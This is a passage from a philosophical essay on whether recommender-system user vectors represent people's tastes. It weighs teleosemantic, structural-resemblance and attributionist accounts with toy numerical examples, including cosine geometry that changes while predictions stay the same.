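The two systems rank A and B in opposite orders. Yet A's number in the click system is the same as B's number in the survey system, and both systems multiply it by the same film vector. A's number is correct if A clicks on 40% of the romances shown, and B's is correct if B says yes after 40% of the romances B finishes. Because the numbers are identical, we can find this difference only by knowing how each system was trained.

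Survey answers, like star ratings, are behaviour, though they are closer to testimony than clicks are. Some people say yes to be polite, and training on survey answers would also make the system better at predicting those polite answers. Still, engineers who choose surveys to learn what people enjoy have a better case for saying that the system's function involves enjoyment.

If history determines content, a system with no history should have no content, however well it works. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment makes this hard to accept. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of Davidson that would talk and act just as he does. Teleosemantics implies that the copy's brain states are not about anything. Landau and Keren think the case is especially relevant to AI because language models are highly organised but did not evolve.

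This problem is common in recommenders, because systems often start a new account with random numbers. Suppose a new user, C, happens to get (1.2, −0.4). Films will then get the same scores for C as for A, and those scores might happen to be accurate. On Shea's account, the vector still represents nothing about C, because random numbers do not correlate with what C does. Millikan's theory might give a different answer, because the scoring layer has a history even though C's vector does not. The layer's usual rule might therefore give the random numbers a content that happens to be true.

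If chance had assembled the entire recommender, its vectors would at first have no content under either theory. Shea argues that before a system has any history, there is no good reason to call one of its outcomes a success and another a failure, so there is nothing for correct or incorrect representation to explain. Dretske makes a similar point about a car assembled by accident in a junkyard storm. Its fuel gauge does not move with the fuel, but the gauge isn't broken, because nobody built it to measure anything.

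Shea's version is also easier to accept than one that requires evolution, because a system can start acquiring content after a short period of feedback. C's vector would start to represent something about C after a few rounds of clicks. Shea's version also covers a trained recommender copied to another server, since the copy exists because the original worked.

### What word embeddings describe

The closest published analysis is of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, in *Mind & Language*, applies consumer-based teleosemantics of Millikan's kind to a single algorithm for producing them. Mallory (2023), an earlier talk of the same title, used Word2Vec as its case. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published Word2Vec in 2013, and it is simple enough to analyse in full.

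One common version of Word2Vec is very similar to the toy recommender. It gives every word one vector for its appearances as the main word and another for its appearances as a neighbour. Training raises the dot product for pairs of words that occur close together in a text, such as "cat" and "purr", and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. If there is one random pair for each real pair, and the vectors are long enough to fit the data, the dot product settles at

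ln(how often the pair occurs / how often it would occur by chance)

A score of 0.69 therefore corresponds to a pair that occurs twice as often as chance would produce.

Mallory argues that word embeddings both describe and direct, and that they describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. On this analysis, the embedding for "cat" describes how people use the word "cat" rather than cats themselves. Millikan calls states that both describe and direct "pushmi-pullyu representations", after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The bee's dance is an example, because it describes where the nectar is and directs other bees to it.

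Mallory's paper is about words, but its account extends easily to recommenders if we replace words with users and neighbouring words with films. The facts described are then patterns of interaction. A's second number describes how often A clicks on romances when the system shows them, and it directs the ranking layer to put romances lower on A's page. A bee's dance is closely tied to one kind of response and still has content that can be false. The same could be true of A's number, so the vector may hold more than an instruction, contrary to the earlier suggestion.

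Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, and user vectors need a similar distinction. Flipping the sign of the second number in every user and film vector changes what that number means for A, but A's whole vector, read together with the film vectors, still describes the same pattern of clicks.

Mallory also argues that word embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, because transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of what they represent. If a bee turns its dance by 10 degrees, for example, the direction the dance represents also turns by 10 degrees, so even a dance at an angle no bee has used before represents a definite direction. In the toy recommender, adding 0.4 to A's second number changes the click rate it describes from 40% to 50%, and the same rule applies to values no user has had yet.

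A recommender can affect what users click, whereas producing word vectors does not change the text Word2Vec learns from. If the recommender ranks romances low, they appear near the bottom of A's page, where people click less. A's click rate may then fall because of the ranking, in which case the number that led to the ranking has helped make its own description true.

### Taste, disposition or click

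Patterns of interaction are one link in a causal chain. A taste for romances makes someone more disposed to click on them, the disposition leads to a click, the click goes into a log, and the log changes the vector. A theory of content has to determine which link the vector represents.

The frog case has a different structure, so it doesn't settle this. The food and the small dark thing are the same object, and the frog's eye responds to its being small and dark, not to its being food. A taste is an earlier cause of the click, more like an object whose reflected light reaches the eye. Neander's rule for such causal chains is that if natural selection favoured responding to both the object and the light, the state represents the object, because responding to the light was a means of responding to the object and not the reverse.

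Under this rule, a recommender's user vector could represent taste only if training selected it for responding to taste. Training on clicks gives little reason to think the vector was selected this way, because a partner's clicks on A's account change it exactly as A's own clicks do, and predicting them reduces the error just as much.

Shea's criterion can be worked through with numbers. Suppose a service has 100 users. Half of them click on 60% of the romances they see and have a second number of 0.4, while the other half click on 40% and have −0.4. Taste and clicking usually go together, but not always:

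| | Second number 0.4, clicks on 60% | Second number −0.4, clicks on 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys romances | 40 people | 10 people |
| Does not enjoy romances | 10 people | 40 people |

A positive second number raises the probability that someone enjoys romances from 0.50 to 0.80, so it carries information about taste that a system could use. It also carries information about the disposition to click. Under Shea's criterion, what the number represents depends on which of the two correlations more directly explains the system's success.

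If the task function is to predict clicks, the disposition to click explains the predictions' success better than taste does. The predictions are accurate for all 100 people, including the 20 whose clicks do not match their tastes. If the number had followed taste perfectly, the predictions would have been wrong for those 20. The correlation with taste helps only because people who enjoy romances tend to click on them.

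The best candidate for what the vector was trained to track is A's continuing tendency to click on about 40% of the romances shown. The vector matches the log most closely, but matching the log gives accurate predictions only while A's habits last. If they change tomorrow, the 40% figure will still match the log but the predictions will fail. A single future click is too narrow a candidate, because a prediction of 40% is not false just because A clicks once. Whether a tendency like A's counts as a state of mind is a separate issue.

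Now suppose engineers use the same vectors in an autoplay feature designed to play films people will enjoy. It plays a romance to the 50 people whose second number is positive, and 40 of them enjoy it. The number's correlation with taste explains this success directly, and the disposition to click matters only because it usually goes with taste. In this feature the second number represents taste, even though the vectors haven't changed, and it is wrong about 20 people.

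Someone might object that "a disposition to click" mixes too many things to be the content. Shea requires the correlation to hold for a single reason across cases. Suppose a shade of green is a sign of harmful bacteria on meat and happens also to be a sign of a plant toxin on leaves. A person who learned to avoid the colour on meat and then avoids it on leaves is right only by accident. Clicks on romances likewise have different causes, such as a love of the genre or a shared account.

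A defender can reply that there is a single reason after all, which is that viewing habits tend to last whatever first caused them. That seems good enough when the system uses A's own record to predict A's next click on a familiar kind of film. It is less convincing when the system uses other people's behaviour to predict how A will respond to something unfamiliar. Such predictions work best if people with similar records have them for similar reasons, and shared taste is an obvious candidate for such a reason.

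The strongest case that a user vector represents taste comes from what it was trained to track. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that although training rewards a language model only for predicting words, representing the world can be a means to that end. A model would predict a physics book's text better if it represented some of the physics, so training could select for that. In the same way, a recommender might predict clicks better by representing the tastes behind them. The toy system cannot do this, because its one number for romances goes straight into the click prediction. A larger network could have a state that varies with taste and a later stage that computes how taste, page position and time of day combine to produce a click.

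Dretske proposed that a creature represents a distant condition, rather than nearer signs of it, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that condition. Otherwise, a fixed list of nearer signs could be the content instead. For example, some ocean bacteria use tiny internal magnets to swim down towards water with little oxygen, where they thrive. Since the magnet is their only guide, we can say equally well that it represents the lack of oxygen or the direction of the magnetic field. A user vector that only ever learns from clicks has the same ambiguity. There is a better case that a vector represents the user's taste if it learns from clicks, purchases, ratings and survey answers, and can take on new kinds of evidence later.

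However, the philosopher Barry Loewer pointed out that a creature stops learning when it dies, so its list of signs is finite. The same is true of a recommender once its engineers stop training it. Dretske's proposal would then have to depend on what the system could have learned, not only on what it did learn.

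## Whether resemblance between the vectors and people's minds makes them representations

So far, we have considered whether A's second number has content on its own, because of what it correlates with and what training shaped it to do. But engineers also interpret the relations between user vectors. If the angle between two users' vectors is small, they say that the two people have similar tastes. If they are right, the arrangement of the vectors resembles something about people's minds, much as the arrangement of dots on a map resembles that of a country's towns. Many philosophers think this kind of resemblance can help make something a representation.

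The resemblance is abstract, since nothing in a list of numbers looks like a taste for horror. Shea defines it as a match between relations. Take a set of vehicles, a relation V that can hold between them, and a relation H that can hold between things in the world. There is a structural correspondence if some mapping f assigns a thing to each vehicle so that, for every pair of vehicles v₁ and v₂,

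V(v₁, v₂) holds if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds

On a map, f assigns a town to each dot, V could be the relation "within 5 cm of" between dots, and H the relation "within 5 km of" between towns. For user vectors, f assigns a person to each vector, V could be "at an angle of less than 30 degrees to" between vectors, and H "has similar tastes to" between people. In practice, the match only has to be close enough to be useful.

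### What maps and place cells do

The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski argues that an internal state works as a representation if it works the way a map does. Facchin sets out the four conditions this involves:

- **Resemblance:** the vehicle is structurally similar to its target.
- **Exploitation:** the system uses that similarity to guide what it does about the target.
- **Decouplability:** the system can use the vehicle without being in contact with the target.
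- **Detectable error:** the system can find out that the vehicle is wrong.

A street map meets all four conditions. Its layout matches the city's, we use the layout to choose a route, we can do so before we visit the city, and if we keep getting lost when we follow the map, we conclude that it is wrong.

The best-known biological example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region containing "place cells", each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Shea points out that this firing alone does not give the rat a map, because the rat could use each cell separately, for example by learning to pull a lever whenever the cell for the top-right corner fires. The map comes from the connections between the cells. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate each other, and when the rat is resting, they fire in sequences that correspond to routes. Before the rat sets out, some of these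 sequences lead to places where it has found food.

Current evidence suggests that rats plan routes this way. In Shea's simplified version, the rat runs through several sequences of cell firing and follows the one that finishes soonest. This picks out a short route only because cells that activate each other correspond to places that are close together. The rat is therefore exploiting a resemblance while it is away from those places.

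A stored user vector easily counts as decouplable, because it persists between A's visits. It also comes close to having detectable error, because each click can be used to measure how far the system's prediction was off. However, the training rule uses that one error to adjust both A's vector and the film's vector, without determining whether the prediction was wrong about A or about the film. Facchin raises a similar doubt about Gładziejewski's condition, since we can get lost by misreading a good map as well as by following a bad one.

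### Why resemblance alone is cheap

Resemblance is so easy to find that we learn very little from it. Suppose a third user, D, joins A and B, and A is taller than B, who is taller than D. We can define a relation that holds from A's vector to B's, from A's to D's and from B's to D's, and between no other vectors. Under that relation, the vectors exactly match the order of the users' heights, even if height never affected their clicks. We can do the same for any set of vectors and any relation among people. Shea observes that, under some mapping, the pebbles on a London parade ground correspond to the settlements and rivers of India.

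Shea tries to avoid this by looking at what the system uses, rather than by allowing only natural relations. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes, so some relation among the calls mirrors height. But a vervet responds to each call separately and never compares them. The correspondence with height makes no difference to what vervets do, so the calls don't represent height.

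Shea therefore calls a correspondence exploitable only if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles and the corresponding relation in the world matters to the system's task functions. As with correlations, the correspondence that most directly explains how the system performs those functions then determines the content.

### Similar tastes or similar histories

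Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this reasoning to systems trained only on text. Researchers have found, for example, that words for similar colours produce similar internal states in a language model, so the relations among the states modestly match the relations among the colours. Williams describes two alternatives to the explanation that the model represents colours. The match might be a coincidence, or the model might be using a resemblance to an intermediate structure, such as the statistics of how people use colour words, which in turn resembles the colours.

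If user vectors match people's tastes across a large service, that is presumably because tastes affect clicks and clicks shape the vectors, rather than by coincidence. The intermediate structure is a much more serious rival explanation, and an obvious candidate for that structure is the pattern of who consumes what alongside whom.

We can measure that structure without considering anyone's mind. One common method is to count the films two people have both watched and divide by the square root of the product of their totals. If one person has watched four films, another has watched nine, and they have three in common, their overlap is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5. People with similar tastes tend to have a high overlap, so vectors that mirror overlap will also mirror taste to some extent, even if the system makes no use of the match with taste.

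Similarity in taste does not always match overlap in viewing history. Two people with the same tastes may have little overlap because one of them joined the service last week. Two others may have a high overlap because the service put the same heavily promoted series on both their home pages.

Williams uses such differences to design a test. In text, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so word statistics differ from the facts about capitals. Researchers could adjust a model's internal states to fit the facts more closely, then adjust them to fit the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. The equivalent for a recommender would be to adjust the user vectors to fit people's tastes better, as measured by a survey, then adjust them to fit viewing histories better, and compare the recommender's performance.

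The system's task determines what counts as an improvement. Williams discusses an experiment in which Chen and colleagues pushed models' internal states towards or away from the true coordinates of cities, then checked whether the models named the right countries. They did not compare the effect with that of a rival structure. The models had learned only to predict text, so Williams thinks the experiment should have measured how probable the answers were rather than whether they were true. By the same reasoning, a test on a recommender trained on clicks should measure how well it predicts clicks, not how much people enjoy the films.

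Such a test could still favour taste, because estimating tastes may be a step towards predicting clicks. In Williams's parallel case, a model that must imitate someone who is bad at geography starts from the true capitals and then adjusts its answers away from them.

If a system represents something, the test identifies what it represents, but the test cannot establish whether the system represents anything. Facchin points out that a gun also works better the more closely the position of its firing pin matches the position of its trigger, yet the firing pin does not represent the trigger.

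### The same predictions from a different geometry

Using the angles between user vectors to compare users' tastes has a more basic problem in many recommenders. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that these angles can change drastically while all of a system's predictions stay the same.

Engineers usually measure the angle by its cosine, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. For A (1.2, −0.4) and B (1.2, 0.4), the dot product is 1.44 − 0.16 = 1.28. Both vectors have length √1.60, so the cosine is 1.28/1.60 = 0.80, and we would call A and B similar.

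We can divide every user's first number by 10 and multiply every user's second number by 10, then do the reverse to the films, so that the horror film becomes (10, 0) and the romance becomes (0, 0.1). Suppose user D has the vector (−1.2, −0.4), which means that D avoids horror and clicks on romances as rarely as A does.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User A | (1.2, −0.4) | (0.12, −4) |
| User B | (1.2, 0.4) | (0.12, 4) |
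| User D | (−1.2, −0.4) | (−0.12, −4) |
| A's score for the horror film | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A's score for the romance | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Cosine between A and B | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| Cosine between A and D | −0.80 | 1.00 |

The factors of 10 cancel in every score, so every user gets the same recommendations as before. But the vectors for A and B, which were similar, now point in almost opposite directions, and A's closest match is now D. Other measures of closeness change too. The straight-line distance between A and B grows from 0.8 to 8, while the distance between A and D shrinks from 2.4 to 0.24.

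This is possible because the scoring layer takes in one user's vector and one film's vector at a time and never compares two users, just as a vervet monkey responds to one alarm call at a time. Even if the angles between users' vectors perfectly matched how similar their tastes are, the match would not affect the scores.

The system does exploit the relation between users and films. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) describes a user and an item as compatible when their vectors point the same way, and describes the user vector as, "roughly speaking", the user's preferences. A's scores put the films in the same order as A's likelihood of clicking on them, and scrambling that order would make A's recommendations worse.

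A's preferences also rank the films, and that ranking is a fact about A's mind. But as with A's second number, A's tendency to click explains successful click predictions more directly than A's taste does.

However, user vectors do affect one another during training. Suppose A clicks on the romance while the film vectors are still being trained. With the same error (0.60) and learning rate (0.5) as before, training adds 0.30 times A's vector to the romance's vector. B's score for the romance then changes by 0.30 times the dot product of A's and B's vectors, or 0.30 × 1.28 = 0.38. In the stretched version, the same click would change B's score by 0.30 × (−15.99) = −4.80.

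Two systems that make identical predictions today can therefore learn different things from the same click, so the relation between users can matter. But this relation helps training here only if A's clicks on a film are a good guide to B's. Shared taste could make them a good guide, and so could exposure to the same advertising.

### Which kinds of training fix the geometry

Whether training leaves the axes free to stretch depends largely on regularisation, the measures (such as the constant λ) that stop a model from memorising its training data. Steck and colleagues compare two common kinds in a linear model that builds each user vector by adding up vectors for the items the user has consumed.

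One kind penalises the size of the user vectors and the item vectors separately, as λ does, which removes the freedom to stretch them. In the example, the squares of all the numbers for the three users and two films add up to 6.8 before the stretch and about 148 after it, so the two versions no longer score equally well on the training objective. The vectors can still rotate together or flip their signs, but neither change affects the angles between them.

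The other kind of penalty applies to the product of the two sets of vectors, which determines the predictions. Stretching leaves the product and the penalty unchanged, so training still doesn't determine how the vectors are stretched. In linear models, this penalty is equivalent to a popular technique called denoising or dropout, which hides random parts of each user's history during training. Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which this method predicted new data better than separate penalties did. Engineers who care only about accuracy may therefore have good reason to choose a method that leaves the angles between users undetermined.

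Their analysis also gives an example of Williams's intermediate structure. If the vectors have as many numbers as there are items, one permitted scaling makes the cosine between two users equal to the overlap in their histories. The person with four films and the person with nine would have a cosine of 0.5, and the geometry would only restate who watched what. Another permitted scaling makes every item similar only to itself.

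To test shorter vectors, the researchers simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. With 50 numbers per vector, three reasonable scalings of one trained model produced very different similarities between items.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. If training forces every item vector to have a length of 1, the stretch is impossible, because it would give the horror film a length of 10. Bouhsine's proof overlooks some special cases, such as a catalogue in which the numbers in each item's vector differ only in sign, but these cases do not arise in a large and varied catalogue.

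Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the cosine already ignores length and still went from 0.80 to −1.00. Bouhsine accepts that the problem is real for classic matrix factorisation and for "two-tower" models (one network for users, another for items) when their training does not fix the vectors' lengths.

Even when the angles are fixed, the scores can also depend on the vectors' lengths. *Unifying Graph Convolution and Contrastive Learning in Collaborative Filtering* (2024) got its best results by training on cosines and then scoring with dot products, which depend on length as well as angle. The lengths turned out to reflect popularity. Such a system therefore ranks films partly by how popular each one is with everyone, which is not a fact about A's tastes.

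*GemiRec* (2025) points out that if the item vectors leave some directions unused, the user vectors can also vary in those directions without making the training objective worse. Suppose we add a third number to every vector and set it to zero for every film. A could then be (1.2, −0.4, 5) and B could be (1.2, 0.4, −5). Their cosine would be −0.89, but their scores would not change. A penalty on the size of user vectors would shrink A's and B's third numbers towards zero.

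Steck and colleagues suggest comparing users by their predicted scores instead of their vectors. A's scores for the two films are 1.2 and −0.4, and B's are 1.2 and 0.4, which gives a cosine of 0.80 however we stretch the axes. This is a valid measure of similarity, but only of similarity in predicted clicks. Separate penalties give a unique set of angles, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those angles best reflect similarity in meaning. A unique geometry could still reflect users' tastes poorly, or reflect them well without the system ever using it.

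### Systems that look up similar users

Some recommenders do use the relation between users. They find the users most similar to A and recommend whatever those people liked. If such a system used the vectors in the table and only A's closest match, it would copy B before the stretch and D after it. A's home page would go from plenty of horror to hardly any. The system is therefore sensitive to the relation between users, and how well it works depends on whether that relation matches something in the world.

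What it has to match again depends on the task. *Theoretically Sound Item Similarity Measures for Recommender Systems* (2026) analyses the equivalent method for items, in which a table of similarities produces the scores directly. The entries are calculated from how often people consume two items together, and the similarity measures differ in how they correct for popularity. Suppose 100 people watched one film, 400 watched another, and 40 watched both. The cosine measure gives 40/√(100 × 400) = 0.20. A measure based on conditional probability divides by the second film's total alone, giving 40/400 = 0.10.

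If we apply the same method to users, the similarities between their vectors come entirely from shared histories. When the system exploits these similarities, it is using the intermediate structure itself. If its task is to predict clicks, we can explain why it succeeds without mentioning taste.

A different task could change this. Suppose a service uses its user vectors to sort people into film clubs, and keeps the groupings whose members report enjoying the same films. How well the clubs work depends directly on whether people with nearby vectors have similar tastes. Two people who watched the same heavily promoted series but disagreed about it would be a bad match, however much their viewing overlapped. On Shea's account, the closeness of two vectors in this system would represent a similarity between two people's tastes. This content would be about people's minds, but it would concern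 how two people's tastes compare, not what either person likes.

### Thermostats that seem to pass

In 2021 Facchin argued that exploited resemblance is not enough for representation, because some receptors meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions yet act only as links in a causal chain.

The metal strip in a thermostat gets longer as the room gets hotter, so the order of its lengths mirrors the order of the temperatures. Gładziejewski and the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski had replied to such cases that the thermostat does not exploit this order. We could reassign the lengths at random, and the thermostat would work just as well if each length still corresponded to one temperature and triggered the right response.

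Facchin answers that another resemblance, in the order of events, does matter. If the room goes from cold to warm to hot, the strip has to go through the corresponding states in the same order, or the furnace will come on at the wrong moment. Likewise, if a leopard appears and then an eagle, the vervets' leopard call has to come before their eagle call, or vervets will die.

Facchin uses robots as examples for decouplability and detectable error. One robot had to follow a moving target. When the target was out of sight, random activity in one of the robot's receptors made it spin round to look for the target. Another robot's receptors responded to the difference between expected and actual sensory input, and this difference drove its motors. It learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze, although it had no contact with the reward at the start.

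Facchin's final example is an imaginary smoke alarm that has to keep ringing after a fire goes out, because toxic fumes linger near the floor, where its sensor cannot detect them. The designer adds a capacitor, a part that stores charge while the alarm is ringing and releases it afterwards. A longer fire produces more fumes and leaves more charge in the capacitor, so the alarm keeps ringing for about as long as the fumes last. A timer and a heat-sensitive strip switch the alarm off if there was never any heat, which corrects false alarms. The capacitor now meets all four conditions, even though it works just like a battery.

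One reply is to accept that a few complicated receptors are representations. This would not make everything a representation, because ordinary thermostats are not decouplable and cannot detect their own errors. Facchin objects that adding the timer does not change what the capacitor does, so it is hard to see why it would make the capacitor a representation. Another reply is that the difference is one of degree. A map has many relations that its user can exploit, whereas the resemblance in time amounts to little more than the strip being right at each moment. This seems reasonable, but it leaves open how much structure a representation needs.

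The most effective reply came from Facchin's own later work, *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, which withdraws the claim that receptors meet the conditions for being maps. A map is a single object whose parts correspond to the parts of a city. A single length of the thermostat's strip does not resemble a temperature in this way. The resemblance belongs either to the whole range of lengths, which Facchin calls a structural space, or to the sequence of lengths over time, which Facchin calls structural dynamics. The same point seems to apply to the capacitor, since no single amount of charge has parts that match the parts of a cloud of fumes. Facchin remains sceptical that the brain contains structural representations of any kind, but now needs other arguments for that view.

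The retraction helps defend maps, but not user vectors much. A's vector is not a map of A, because −0.4 doesn't correspond to a part of A the way a dot corresponds to a town. The resemblance engineers notice belongs to the whole collection of vectors, and that collection is a structural space. Facchin observes that philosophers mostly use structural spaces to explain what a state represents, having already assumed that it represents something. A plot in which horror fans cluster together therefore doesn't meet the job description challenge.

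A's list of scores is more like a map than A's vector is. It is a single object with one part for each film, and the system acts on the order of the parts. The user model that engineers run offline fits another of Facchin's categories, the structural simulation, in which computational states follow one another as the states of the target do. Such a model can simulate a month of someone's viewing in seconds, so it doesn't have to keep time with the person to succeed, whereas a thermostat does have to keep time with the room. It can also be wrong about how someone's preferences develop and still predict their choices correctly, if its errors about what they want and about how wants lead to clicks cancel out.

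## The view that people, not the vector, do the attributing

When a nurse reads 39°C on a thermometer, the nurse comes to believe that the patient has a fever, and we can fully explain what happens on the ward without supposing that the thermometer believes anything. User vectors might be similar. Perhaps nothing in A's vector is about A's mind, and the attributing starts only when somebody relies on the recommendations or the service acts on them. Or perhaps the system's outputs are about A, but only because of facts outside the network, such as how people trained it.

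### Operators who read minds with software

Peters (2022), in *Reclaiming Control*, asks whether websites that track our clicks are mindreading, that is, attributing mental states to people to predict, explain or influence what they do. The answer depends partly on the kind of tracking.

Peters's category of simple tracking includes ordinary collaborative filtering, in which the system recommends what users with overlapping records have chosen. It predicts that people who have done some things online will do others, and never puts anyone into a psychological category. According to Peters, it does not represent the recommended items as the user's preferences. The toy recommender also seems to do simple tracking, since A's −0.4 has no label and is used only to calculate a click probability.

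Psychometric tracking explicitly assigns psychological features to people. Peters's example is a 2015 study by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, who collected Facebook likes and personality surveys from more than 86,000 volunteers and trained a model to predict the survey results from the likes. Given 300 likes from someone new, the model could predict many of that person's traits and attitudes more accurately than their spouse could.

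Peters agrees with the philosopher Shannon Spaulding that attributing a trait also attributes mental states, though some researchers think it is only behaviour-reading. Spaulding points out that when we call an elderly woman nurturing, we expect more than that she will buy presents for her grandchildren, which she could do resentfully. We also assume that she cares about them.

Even so, Peters does not think the software reads minds by itself. Mindreading requires a mind and, on the usual view, some grasp of the difference between how things are and how someone believes them to be. Peters says the website software of 2022 lacked that grasp. On Peters's account, the mindreading comes from the website's operators. They check the recommendations against what users do and retrain the system when it performs badly, so Peters counts them as part of the tracking process.

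To show that operators attribute mental states, Peters imagines one who uses a recommender to increase sales and remarks that the system recommends an item to a user, but that this doesn't mean the user is likely to want it. The remark sounds odd because it is hard to see why anyone who believed it would use the system. It would not sound odd if the operator said that the recommendation does mean the user is likely to want the item. Peters concludes that operators at least implicitly attribute wants to users, and that a process that includes operators therefore involves mindreading.

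The oddness is evidence about the speaker. Someone who bought a barometer to forecast storms would sound just as odd if they said that it was falling but that this didn't mean a storm was likely. They rely on the barometer as evidence, and they are using "mean" as in "smoke means fire". The oddness doesn't show whether the barometer represents storms. Peters could accept this, since the argument only requires the operator to do the attributing, but then the argument doesn't give A's vector any content.

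It may not show much about operators either. An operator who earns money from advertising could naturally say that the system recommends a video because A will click on it, and that A will regret doing so. Operators' beliefs also tend to be general, and someone who believes that most people who buy paint need brushes does not yet have a belief about the next customer. Peters suggests that operators asked to justify a recommendation would mention the user's preferences. They probably would, but at a service with millions of users, it is possible that no employee has ever thought about A.

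### Could the vector be part of someone's mindreading?

Peters also claims, more boldly, that the computers are sometimes part of the operators' mindreading and not just tools for it. This relies on the hypothesis of extended cognition, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook. They argue that the notebook partly realises Otto's belief about where a museum is, because it guides him there just as memory guides other people.

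Peters draws five conditions for extended cognition from this literature:

- We would call the process cognitive if it happened in someone's head.
- The device is reliably available, and the person typically uses it for the task.
- The person automatically accepts what it provides.
- The information is easy to get at.
- The person and the device continuously affect each other.

Peters thinks online recommendation meets the first condition, because a bookseller who worked out customers' tastes from handwritten notes would be mindreading. For the last condition, Peters points to operators who measure the system's output, adjust the system and measure again. Critics of extended cognition object that something can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it. Peters replies, following the philosopher Orestis Palermos, that in a tight enough loop we can no longer separate one side's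 inputs from the other's outputs. For example, an astronomer refocusing a telescope sees an image that depends partly on the astronomer's last adjustment. Peters does not defend extended cognition, so the argument depends on accepting it.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the operators' loop has little to do with A. Operators mostly look at totals across many users, while the loop that changes A's second number runs between A and the system. Peters has a version for this loop too, in which users read their own minds. Suppose A opens the app with no idea what to watch and clicks on a romance. A's second number rises, more romances appear, and A realises they want a romance tonight. The vector contributes to an attribution about A's mind, although A makes the attribution. Peters accepts that such a loop may also shape what A wants.

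This case seems unlikely to meet the condition of automatic acceptance. Otto goes to the address in his notebook, but most of us scroll past most of what a home page recommends. The toy system predicts that A will ignore six out of ten romances.

Something can also be part of a process without having content of its own. A single brain cell can help to realise a belief about a museum without representing a museum. Otto's note is about the museum because he wrote it in a language, but nobody wrote the −0.4 in the vector to record anything.

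Peters adds that the extended view has ethical benefits. For instance, if a personalisation algorithm is part of a user's mind, changing it without consent might count as a personal assault. That could give lawyers a reason to adopt the view, but it isn't evidence that the view is true.

### Treating someone as though they want something

King (2019), in *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition*, looks at the same kind of collaborative filtering and holds that it does attribute mental states. King and Peters describe nearly identical steps in the software, but King uses a broader notion of attribution. Judging that a person has an aim counts as attribution, and so does stating the aim, drawing inferences from it or "treating the person as though she has that aim". A system that offers A a particular film is treating A as though A aims to watch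 it.

King also uses "aims" broadly, for mental states that dispose someone to pursue or accept something. These range from detailed plans to the interest King's old dog Petey took in rabbits.

Attribution in this sense doesn't require understanding the person. In King's example, Sara has just bought a swimsuit, a towel, sunglasses and a shampoo that removes chlorine. We could reason that swimsuits are for swimming, sunglasses are for being outdoors and only a pool would explain the shampoo, so she is planning a trip to an outdoor pool. Here we make sense of her as a rational agent, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. Or we could find thousands of people with Sara's age, income and purchases, notice that most of them are about to visit an outdoor pool, and conclude that she is too. King calls this the statistical stance.

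Both routes lead to the same conclusion about Sara's aim, and the statistical one may well be more accurate. King objects to it on moral grounds, arguing that collaborative filtering always assumes a person will want what similar people want, and that this is presumptuous.

But if treating someone as though they have an aim is enough to attribute one to them, then an automatic door attributes aims. It opens for anyone who walks towards it, including someone who is only stepping aside to let a pram past. Its sensor is a receptor like the thermostat's strip, so we would again find mental attributions in almost every device that responds to people.

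We could also require that the treatment change with evidence about the person's aims. A shop that recommends its most profitable film to everybody would then attribute nothing. The toy recommender would meet this requirement, since A's page changes when A's clicks do, but we would need a reason to call those clicks evidence of aims and not just predictors of more clicks. King supplies one by assuming that the system is meant to match users' actual aims, so the reason comes from what people intend the system to do.

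The low bar suits King's purpose better than it suits ours. King describes a student, Celina, whose university assigns her a job selling merchandise because an administrator assumes that a cheerful, attractive young woman will enjoy the attention. She could object just as strongly if a spreadsheet had made the match, because her complaint is about how the university treated her. That doesn't depend on whether anything in the spreadsheet represented her.

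King's view also has an odd consequence for vectors. The horror film gets the top score for both A and B, so if the app shows each person only their top film, it treats them identically and attributes the same aim to both, even though their vectors differ. Stretching the axes would not change any attribution either. King's account therefore avoids the problem of unfixed geometry, but only because the vector's own content plays no part in the account.

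### What makes a credit score about Lucie

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, are more willing to say that a system's outputs themselves have content. They start from externalism, the view that what our words mean depends partly on facts outside our heads. For example, someone who knows only that Cicero was a Roman can still talk about Cicero. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that this is because the name has come down through a chain of speakers that leads back to Cicero. Cappelen and Dever remove the specifically human details from such theories and apply the rest to AI.

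Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a score of 550, which marks her as a high risk. They need to explain why this output is about credit risk, why it is about Lucie, and why it applies the one to the other.

Training connects the output to risk because people label past cases as high risk or not, and the network learns to reproduce the labels. The labelled cases fix what "high risk" refers to, roughly as an original naming fixes who "Cicero" refers to, so the output can mean high risk even if nobody knows how the network arrives at it.

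Cappelen and Dever connect the output to Lucie through the idea of a mental file, a store of information that we keep about one person or thing. A file is about the person or thing that is the dominant causal source of its information. If SmartCredit's record of Lucie includes another customer's late payment, the record is still about Lucie, but it is wrong about her payment history.

A list containing "Lucie" and "high risk" would not yet classify Lucie as high risk. The last step is to apply the label to her, which Cappelen and Dever explain by the output's function, much as teleosemantics does.

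### From the credit score to the user vector

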